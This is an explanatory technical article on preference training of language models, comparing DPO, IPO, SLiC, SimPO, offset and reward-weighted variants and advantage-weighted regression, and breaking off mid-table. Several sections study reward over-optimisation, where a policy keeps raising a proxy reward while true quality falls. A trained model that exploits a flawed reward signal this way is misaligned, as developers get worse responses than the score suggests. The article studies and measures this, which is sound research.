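# Over-optimisation and the weighting of advantages and reward margins in preference training of language models

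## Preferences, advantages and over-optimisation

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers shift the model towards responses that people, or another model acting as judge, rated above the alternatives. It comes after pre-training, which teaches the model to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that does not use reinforcement learning. Every preference training method has a setting that controls how strongly an estimated difference in quality changes the model. As developers increase that strength, responses often improve for a while and then get worse, even though the score that training maximises may still be rising.

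Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training. Researchers measure the policy's drift from this reference.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

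Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The label records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

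To turn such labels into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

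Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that y₁ is preferred, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. When y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one, the difference is called the reward margin. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a noisy rater, who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

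In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs. This is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, and training minimises −log σ(reward margin) averaged over the dataset. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change any preference probability. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

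### The RLHF objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalises drift from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy, measured in nats. A divergence of one nat means the policy gives its responses, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the reference policy gave them. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a smaller β allows more drift.

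This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Lambert gives the derivation line by line, and it is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving r/β inside the logarithm and normalising by Z(x) leaves the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy therefore matches.

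A toy case shows how much β matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

At β = 1 the policy drifts 0.32 nats from the reference and still produces all three responses. At β = 0.25 it drifts 1.47 nats and produces C almost every time. That is the right outcome if C is the best response, but if the reward model overrated C, the smaller β lets a modest scoring error determine nearly all of the policy's behaviour.

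Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approximates the solution by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy.

### DPO and the implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off from the policy:

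r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The expression for the reward still contains the awkward Z(x), but this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference. DPO can therefore replace the reward with β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with the same loss that RLHF uses for its reward model.

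The implicit reward is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). In the toy case at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the original reward, so the margins between them are unchanged.

DPO and its relatives, such as IPO and SLiC, are called direct alignment algorithms. Their equivalence to RLHF holds at the exact optimum over all possible policies. A real network trained for a limited time on a limited set of pairs may not reach that optimum, and this causes much of the trouble with DPO.

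### Advantages and margins

Reinforcement learning seldom works with raw rewards. If every response to an easy prompt scores between 7 and 9, raw rewards push all of them up, and the useful information sits in small differences between large pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward expected for that prompt:

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

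where V(x) is the mean reward of the current policy's responses to x. Lambert shows that a baseline of this kind leaves the expected update unchanged while reducing its variance. In practice V(x) has to be estimated. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, sample K responses to each prompt and subtract their mean reward. A variant called RLOO leaves the response under evaluation out of the average, which multiplies every advantage by K/(K − 1), or by a third more than one when K is 4.

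The baseline is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it drops out of the comparison:

A(x, chosen) − A(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

If a reward model gives two responses rewards of 8 and 6, and the baseline V(x) is 7.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −1.5, and the margin is 2 whether computed from rewards or advantages. Subtracting the baseline also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because exp(−V(x)/β) is constant for each prompt and Z(x) absorbs it. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Advantages and margins therefore carry the same information for comparing the responses within a pair. Advantages also show how the pair compares with the policy's usual output, which matters for methods that train on single responses but not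 for the Bradley–Terry loss.

This holds for subtraction but not for division. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of sampled responses, as Zeng et al. describe. In a group of two, rewards of 5 and 9 then give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 6.9 and 7.1. A near tie therefore gets as much weight as a clear win, and dividing by the standard deviation in effect gives each prompt its own weight. He et al. instead normalise over the batch, which rescales all the margins in a batch by the same factor and preserves their relative sizes.

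### Three ways to measure the result

Whether a run looks successful depends on what the experimenter measures. The easiest measure to compute is reward accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. The reward may come from a separate reward model or, in DPO, from the policy's own implicit reward, and the two can give different results on the same pairs.

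The figure also depends heavily on which responses are in the test. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected responses that policies produced during RLHF and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. A larger reward model supplied the correct answers. Where a response contained only tokens that the reward model's training data supported, the reward model's accuracy was 75.91%, about the same as on its ordinary test set. Where a response contained unsupported tokens, accuracy fell to 58.10%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so a reward model can score well on its ordinary test set and still guide the later stages of a run badly.

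Judged quality is closer to what developers want than reward accuracy is, because it is based on the text the policy actually writes. Human raters or a judge model compare the policy's responses with a baseline's, and the win rate is how often they prefer the policy's. But a judge model has biases, so its win rate is only an estimate of what people would prefer.

The remaining outcome is performance on prompts unlike the training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes an early test, in which policies trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. Unfamiliar prompts are distinct from the unfamiliar responses in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, since a policy can drift into strange responses on familiar prompts, or receive an unfamiliar prompt after drifting very little.

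### Over-optimisation

The standard demonstration of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

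Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxy alone, using either reinforcement learning, with no explicit KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The gold reward followed a simple curve closely enough that they could fit a formula to it. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

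That rise and fall is over-optimisation, in which further optimisation of the training signal lowers the quality it was meant to raise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence a policy can reach before further optimisation stops helping grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much preference data therefore adds only about 2.3 nats, which makes collecting more data an inefficient remedy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall for DPO, IPO and SLiC, using win rates from GPT-4 in place of gold reward.

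Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but still ranks all responses correctly, so picking the best of n by it cannot systematically lower the true reward. Errors do damage when they favour particular responses, because optimisation selects for those responses.

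### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Authors often use "over-optimisation" to mean overfitting to the preference dataset, which Lambert treats as a separate problem. In overfitting, performance improves on the training examples but declines on held-out examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward diverges from what people want.

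Papers do not always use "overfitting" and "over-optimisation" consistently. *DA-DPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, tests for overfitting by tracking rewards on a held-out tenth of the preference data, but describes its method as reducing "over-optimization on easier samples". Rafailov and colleagues write of "over-fitting" in direct alignment algorithms, but their evidence is a falling win rate at higher KL divergence. It is therefore safer to go by what a paper measures than by the term it uses. A decline in reward accuracy on held-out pairs points to overfitting, while a decline in judged quality as the reward continues to rise points to over-optimisation.

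Even Lambert's distinction is less clear in an actual training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that whatever a model learns from comparisons has to generalise from the dataset to the responses of the optimised policy, and held-out pairs from the same dataset do not test that. The drop from 75.91% to 58.10% that Dai and colleagues measured is a failure to generalise, and it is also a plausible cause of over-optimisation. The two are even harder to distinguish in DPO, because the policy is its own reward model and there is no separate proxy score to monitor. If the win rate of a DPO run starts to fall, the policy may have memorised noise in the pairs or drifted into responses that the pairs never covered, and reward accuracy on held-out pairs would detect only the memorised noise.

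## Where the weight enters a preference loss

In DPO, the loss determines how strongly each preference pair changes the policy. Three settings in the loss affect that strength, and they are easy to confuse. The KL coefficient β sets how much implicit reward one nat of drift from the reference policy is worth. The target margin γ is the reward margin that the policy has to exceed before the loss becomes small. The pair weight w multiplies the whole loss for one pair. All three fit into one formula:

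L = −w · log σ(m − γ), with m = β · h

h = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Here h is the log-ratio difference in nats, which measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The implicit reward margin is m = βh. Plain DPO has w = 1 and γ = 0.

### Four losses in one notation

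The main direct alignment algorithms differ in how they turn the separation between the chosen and rejected responses into a loss. Two of them don't use the reference policy, so the table includes two more symbols. The first, d, is the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The second, a, is the same difference with each log probability divided by the response's length in tokens.

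| Method | Loss for one pair | Point at which the pair stops pushing, if all labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | None; the push fades as h grows |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | h = 1/(2τ) |
| SLiC | max(0, δ − d), plus λ times a fine-tuning loss | d = δ, for the first term |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa − γ) | None; the push fades once βa exceeds γ |

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective of identity preference optimisation (IPO) as the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the policy has only a limited amount to gain by drifting from the reference. DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this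 as the reason DPO over-optimises.

In IPO, τ is the KL coefficient and also sets the target margin between the two responses, which is 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. If the margin exceeds the target, the loss reduces it.

This target is relative to the reference policy, so a perfect IPO fit can leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected response by 8 nats. A policy that moves 5 nats towards the chosen response has an IPO loss of zero but still favours the rejected response by 3 nats.

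SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, whose gradient with respect to the margin is constant until the chosen response leads by δ nats and zero after that. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) set δ to 1.0 and kept the model near its starting point with the fine-tuning loss instead of a KL penalty. Training directly on human-labelled pairs was still unstable. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected this was because the data came from other models.

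Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference policy and used average log probability per token as the reward. β therefore scales the reward and is not a KL coefficient. The target margin is γ, so the chosen response needs a lead of γ/β nats per token over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the lead is half a nat per token. They report that output quality first improves and then degrades as γ increases.

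Other letters also change meaning between papers. The table's τ is written as β in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and as λ in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025). Zhao and colleagues write their margin as β in one equation and δ in another, and use λ for the weight on the fine-tuning loss.

Two forms of the IPO loss have targets that differ by a factor of two for the same coefficient, which is a harder discrepancy to spot. Rafailov and colleagues write DPO, IPO and SLiC as different functions of the same quantity, βh. Their IPO loss is (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. The form in the table puts it at 5 nats at τ = 0.1. The initial gradients with respect to h also differ, with a magnitude of 0.2 for their form and 10 for the table's. It therefore helps to check which form each codebase uses before copying an IPO coefficient between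 them.

### How hard one pair pushes

The size of an update follows from the gradient of the loss. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). Setting z = m − γ gives

∂L/∂m = −w · σ(γ − m)

The reference policy is fixed, so m changes only through the policy's own log probabilities, and the chain rule brings out a factor of β:

∇L = −β · w · σ(γ − m) · (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

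The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Everything in front of it is a single number, the strength of the push. With w = 1, the factor σ(γ − m) takes these values:

| Implicit margin m | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (policy ranks the pair wrongly) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
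| 5 (policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin) | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

Doubling w doubles every number in the table, whereas raising the target margin γ affects some pairs much more than others. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 adds about 5% to the push from a badly misranked pair, but triples it at m = 1 and multiplies it by 18 at m = 5. For very large m the multiplier approaches e^γ, which is about 20 at γ = 3. A larger target margin therefore mostly prolongs training on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

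Pair weights matter mainly when they differ between pairs. If every pair has the same w, the weight only rescales the gradient, much as a change of learning rate would. Even that effect largely disappears with an optimiser such as RMSprop, which *Direct Preference Optimization* used, because RMSprop divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

The factor σ(γ − m) also makes the push fade as m grows. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested a baseline without it, which raised the log probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones at a constant rate. On Reddit summarisation, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. A rejected response's log probability has no lower limit, so a constant push keeps lowering it indefinitely.

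### What β does in DPO

β appears twice in the gradient, once as a multiplier in front and once inside m, and the two effects work against each other. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so h and m are zero for every pair and the push is β/2. A smaller β gives a weaker push at this point, but the push lasts much longer.

| Log-ratio difference h | Push at β = 0.5 | Push at β = 0.1 |
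|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 nats | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 10 nats | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| 20 nats | 0.00002 | 0.012 |

*Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.5 for Reddit summarisation and β = 0.1 for other tasks. At an implicit margin of m = 2, the factor σ(−m) has dropped to 0.12. Reaching that margin requires a log-ratio difference of 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. A difference of 4 nats means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about 55 times what they were under the reference policy. At 20 nats, they are about 485 million times as high.

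These figures are less extreme than they seem, because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens. With two responses of 200 tokens each, an average shift of 0.05 nats per token is enough to reach 20 nats. The quantity h is also different from the policy's KL divergence, which is an average over responses the policy itself writes. Still, every pair keeps pushing the policy for longer when β is smaller, so a smaller β allows more drift even though the method never computes a KL penalty during training.

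β therefore cannot stand in for a pair weight. Changing w for one pair multiplies its push by the same factor at every value of h, whereas changing β alters how far the policy has to move before the push fades.

### When a weight moves the optimum

Whether a weight changes the final policy or only the speed of training depends on the labels. Suppose many raters compare responses A and B, and 60% prefer A. With m as the margin of A over B, the average loss is

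−0.6 · log σ(m) − 0.4 · log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.6, so the fitted margin is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. Multiplying both terms by the same weight w does not move this minimum. Doubling the weight on the majority's labels alone raises the fitted margin to ln(1.2/0.4) = ln 3 = 1.10, which is what the policy would have learned if 75% of raters had preferred A instead of 60%. At β = 0.1, the corresponding log-ratio difference rises from about 4 nats to 11.

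A target margin γ moves the optimum even when it is the same for both labels. With the same 60–40 split, the fitted margin rises to 0.73 when γ = 1 and to 2.32 when γ = 3.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite margin. A pair's weight w therefore has no optimum to move, but it does affect where the policy is when training stops. If plain gradient descent could adjust each pair's margin separately, the margin would eventually grow like log(wt), where t is the number of steps. Doubling w would then add about ln 2, or 0.69, to the margin late in training, which is about 7 nats of log-ratio difference at β = 0.1. A real network shares its parameters across pairs, so extra weight on one pair also shifts the compromise between that pair and the others.

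Label smoothing gives unanimous pairs a finite optimum by assigning a share ε of each pair's loss to the reversed label. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the DPO version of this loss, with ε as the rate at which labels are wrong. At ε = 0.1, the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. The paper's own method instead adjusts γ for each pair during training.

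### Offsets based on the size of the preference

None of the four losses in the table takes account of how much better the chosen response was. Yet scores are often available, from a classifier or from raters who grade each response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, used them to set a separate target margin for each pair. Their method, ODPO, is DPO with

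γ = α · f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. At α = 0 the method reduces to DPO. The offset has a natural reading in the noisy-rater model behind Bradley–Terry. Plain DPO maximises the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is the larger of the two, while ODPO maximises the probability that it is larger by at least γ.

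In the main experiments f was the natural logarithm and α was 1. If g is the score gap, then γ = ln g, and the push becomes

σ(ln g − m) = g / (g + e^m)

At the start of training, when m = 0, a pair with a gap of 2 gets a push of 0.67 and a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.09. A gap below 1 makes the offset negative, so near ties get less push than in plain DPO. As m grows, the expression approaches g · e^(−m), the push that plain DPO would give with a pair weight of g, so later in training the logarithmic offset works much like a weight proportional to the score gap.

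Amini and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, training with many values of β and recording each run's reward and KL divergence. They then looked at the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beat on both measures. ODPO produced all of the runs on the front with 5,000 preference pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all of them again with 10,000. In a second experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to produce less toxic text. ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs the two methods were closer, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%.

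The evidence from summarisation is weaker. Amini and colleagues set the offsets from human quality grades on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 prompts. ODPO's win rates at five sampling temperatures were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. With 100 prompts the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split.

Two further tests on film reviews compared ways of scaling the offset. Larger values of α brought higher reward but also more drift, so raising α has partly the same effect as lowering β. When f was the logarithm, policies reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, but when f was the raw gap, they needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward.

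### Reward-gap weights and the policy gradient

The other way to use the size of a preference is to put it in the pair weight. The best argument for doing so comes from reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward difference enters the update directly. Consider pairs of responses drawn independently from the current policy. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r] = E[Δr · (∇log π(better) − ∇log π(worse))]

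where Δr is the reward of the better response minus that of the worse one, and the average counts each pair once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, prove this by expanding the product of the reward difference and the gradient difference. The cross terms vanish because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero. The direction is the same as in a preference update, but the coefficient is the reward difference itself instead of β · w · σ(γ − m).

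Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example to show the difference between the two coefficients. They set the multiplier on the log-probability difference, the counterpart of DPO's β, to 0.05. In the first pair, the better solution has a reward advantage of 10, and the policy gives the two solutions almost equal probability. In the second, the advantage is only 0.01, but the policy favours the worse solution by 50 nats. An unweighted preference loss gives the first pair a factor of 0.50 and the second a factor of 0.92, whereas the policy gradient's coefficient is a thousand times larger for the first pair than for the second.

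Their remedy is a weight that grows with the reward gap:

w = 1 + λ · (reward gap / average gap in the batch)

In this formula, λ is the strength of the weighting, not a temperature. The full loss also includes the reversed label for every pair, with a weight of 1. This works like the majority-label example, with the reward gap in place of the extra votes. At λ = 1, a pair with an average reward gap has a weight of 2 on its original label and 1 on the reversed label, so its scaled margin settles at ln 2. If the two rewards are tied, the scaled margin settles at zero.

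The experiments concern routing and packing problems, not language. In one of them, the orienteering problem, a solver picks stops on a route of limited length to collect as much prize as possible. On problems with 100 stops, the size used in training, the weighted method collected 33.29 on average and the unweighted one 33.26. On problems with 2,000 stops, without further training, the weighted method collected 134.6 and the unweighted one 49.0. Part of this larger difference may come from the reversed labels, which the unweighted baseline lacked.

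The policy-gradient argument also has limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues state. Closer coefficients bring the two gradients closer, but this guarantees neither convergence nor a higher reward. The identity holds for pairs drawn from the current policy, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset. The expected reward in the formula has no KL penalty, so a perfect match would give the same gradient as maximising reward without one. The reward gap between two pieces of text is also an estimate, unlike the exact score available in a routing problem.

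*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already tested reward-gap weights on language models. It multiplies each pair's loss by R^α, where R is the reward margin under a separate reward model and α lies between 0 and 1. For DPO, the gradient with respect to the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses then has size R^α · β · σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward margin. The reward model affects only the weight R^α, and the gradient still shrinks as m grows.

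The experiments used Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained with and without the weights on a dialogue dataset and on Reddit summarisation. They applied the weights to DPO and to RRHF, an earlier ranking method with a hinge loss. Three language models then judged 300 test responses by majority vote.

| Dataset | Method | Weighted version wins | Ties | Weighted version loses |
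|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | RRHF | 79.0% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| Dialogue | DPO | 41.7% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarisation | RRHF | 47.7% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Summarisation | DPO | 49.7% | 8.0% | 42.3% |

The weighted version did better in every comparison, but only the dialogue result for RRHF is decisive. For DPO on dialogue, the percentages correspond to about 125 wins and 112 losses, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than 40% of the time. For DPO on summarisation, the equivalent probability is about 20%. A heavier weight gave DPO almost no further benefit on dialogue, where the average score from the reward model that supplied the weights was 0.210 without weighting, 0.279 at α = 0.5 and 0.281 at α = 1.

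The quality of the weights depends on the reward model, which sometimes disagrees with the human label. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Alpaca-7B on the dialogue data, and it agreed with 67.5% of held-out human labels. When the reward model disagrees with the label, R is negative. At α = 1 this makes the weight negative and reverses the update, and at α = 0.5 the formula has no real value. Anyone applying the formula to human-labelled pairs therefore needs a rule for these cases, such as setting the weight to zero.

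Wang and colleagues improved the estimate of the reward difference by training a model to predict it directly from both responses together. The model's accuracy was 71.5%. When they used its predictions as the weights for DPO, the judges preferred the resulting policy in 47.2% of comparisons and the policy trained with ordinary reward-model weights in 40.2%.

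## Weighting responses by their advantage

Reward-gap weights apply to pairs of responses, but reward models score responses one at a time, so a developer can instead weight each response by its own advantage. The standard way to do this is advantage-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method from 2019. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The policy then trains on these responses as if they were example answers, giving more weight to those with higher advantages.

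### From an improved policy to a training weight

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, with two changes. The advantage replaces the reward, and the penalty measures drift from π_old, the policy that wrote the responses, instead of from the reference policy:

E[A(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_old)

The solution has the same form as before:

π*(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · exp(A(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The improved policy is therefore the old one with each response's probability multiplied by exp(A/λ) and then rescaled. The network still has to learn to match π*, so training minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which equals −Σ π*(y|x) · log π(y|x) plus a constant. Substituting the formula for π* turns this sum over all possible responses into an average over responses from π_old, which the developer already has:

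L = −E[exp(A(x, y) / λ) · log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_old

This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning with a weight of exp(A/λ) on each response.

Every weight is positive, so the loss also raises the log probability of bad responses, but less strongly. A bad response loses probability because the probabilities for a prompt must add up to one and better responses take a larger share. When λ is very large, all the weights are close to 1, so the policy imitates its own output and learns nothing on average. When λ is very small, the best response to a prompt gets nearly all the weight, so the policy imitates the best of n samples.

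The loss above leaves out the factor 1/Z(x). For a single prompt, this only changes the step size. Across prompts, it gives extra weight to those whose rewards vary more, because their Z(x) is larger. He and colleagues treat Z(x) as a constant that cannot shift the optimum, which is true only if the network can fit every prompt separately. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, justify setting Z(x) to 1 by assuming that A/λ is small. The weight is then roughly 1 + A/λ, which averages to 1 because the advantages average to zero. With advantages of +1, 0 and −1, the average weight is 1.36 at λ = 1 but about 7,300 at λ = 0.1, so the approximation fails when λ is small.

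### How many responses carry the update

Those three advantages also show how quickly a smaller λ concentrates the update.

| λ | Weight at A = +1 | Weight at A = 0 | Weight at A = −1 | Best response's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 67% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | 87% | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 1 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 1.00 |

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. At λ = 1 that is 4.09² / 8.52 = 1.96, compared with 3 for equal weights. At λ = 0.1 almost all the weight falls on one of the three responses, so if the reward model overrated that response, the other two can't offset the mistake. A developer can also choose an effective sample size and solve for λ.

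Larger batches do not remove the problem. If the advantages in a very large batch follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is e^(−1/λ²) times the batch size, which is 37% of the batch at λ = 1 and 1.8% at λ = 0.5.

These values of λ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the advantages, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. *AWLS* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, compared raw advantages with advantages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It reports an inverse temperature, converted here to λ.

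| λ | Success rate, rescaled advantages | Success rate, raw advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 46.5% |
| 0.33 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 37.0% |

The figures are approximate averages over four tasks and three random seeds. With rescaled advantages, a tenfold change in λ moved the success rate by only three points. Rescaling also limits the spread of the weights, so that at λ = 0.33 the best action can get at most about 20 times the weight of the worst. Raw advantages have no such limit, and they did worse at every setting and worst of all at the heaviest weight. Robot control is very different from text generation, but the weights are calculated in the same way.

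### Direct Advantage Regression

The penalty in advantage-weighted regression limits how far each round can move the policy, but not how far repeated rounds can move it in total, because each round starts where the last one ended. If the rewards stay the same and the network fits each target exactly, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(k · r/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ten rounds at λ = 1 therefore move the policy as far as one round at λ = 0.1.

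Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), the method that He and colleagues proposed, adds a second penalty to deal with this:

E[A(x, y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here π_t is the current policy. The coefficient α does the job that β does in RLHF and DPO, while β in this formula only limits the size of each round. The best policy is a blend of π_ref and π_t, multiplied by exp(A/λ) with λ = α + β. Since the training responses come from π_t, each one needs the weight

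w = (π_ref(y|x) / π_t(y|x))^(α/λ) · exp(A(x, y) / λ)

The first factor, the reference weight, shrinks for responses that the current policy favours much more than the reference policy does. Setting the new policy equal to π_t gives the point where the rounds would stop, π_ref · exp(r/α) / Z(x), which is the RLHF solution with KL coefficient α. So λ controls the size of each step, and α controls how far the policy eventually moves from the reference policy.

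In the main experiments, one round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
2. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the mean of the four scores.
3. The algorithm normalises the advantages over the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. It computes exp(A/λ) with λ = 0.05.
5. It computes the reference weight with α/λ = 0.1, which makes α 0.005.
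6. It multiplies the two weights and clips the product, so that no response gets a weight above 20.
7. The policy trains on the weighted responses, taking four gradient steps per batch of 512, and the next round begins.

The reference weight has a mild effect at these settings. If the current policy makes a response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as the reference policy does, the reference weight is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

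He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B on Reddit summarisation and on two dialogue tasks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts per task. The table gives win rates for each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the algorithm most associated with RLHF.

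| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
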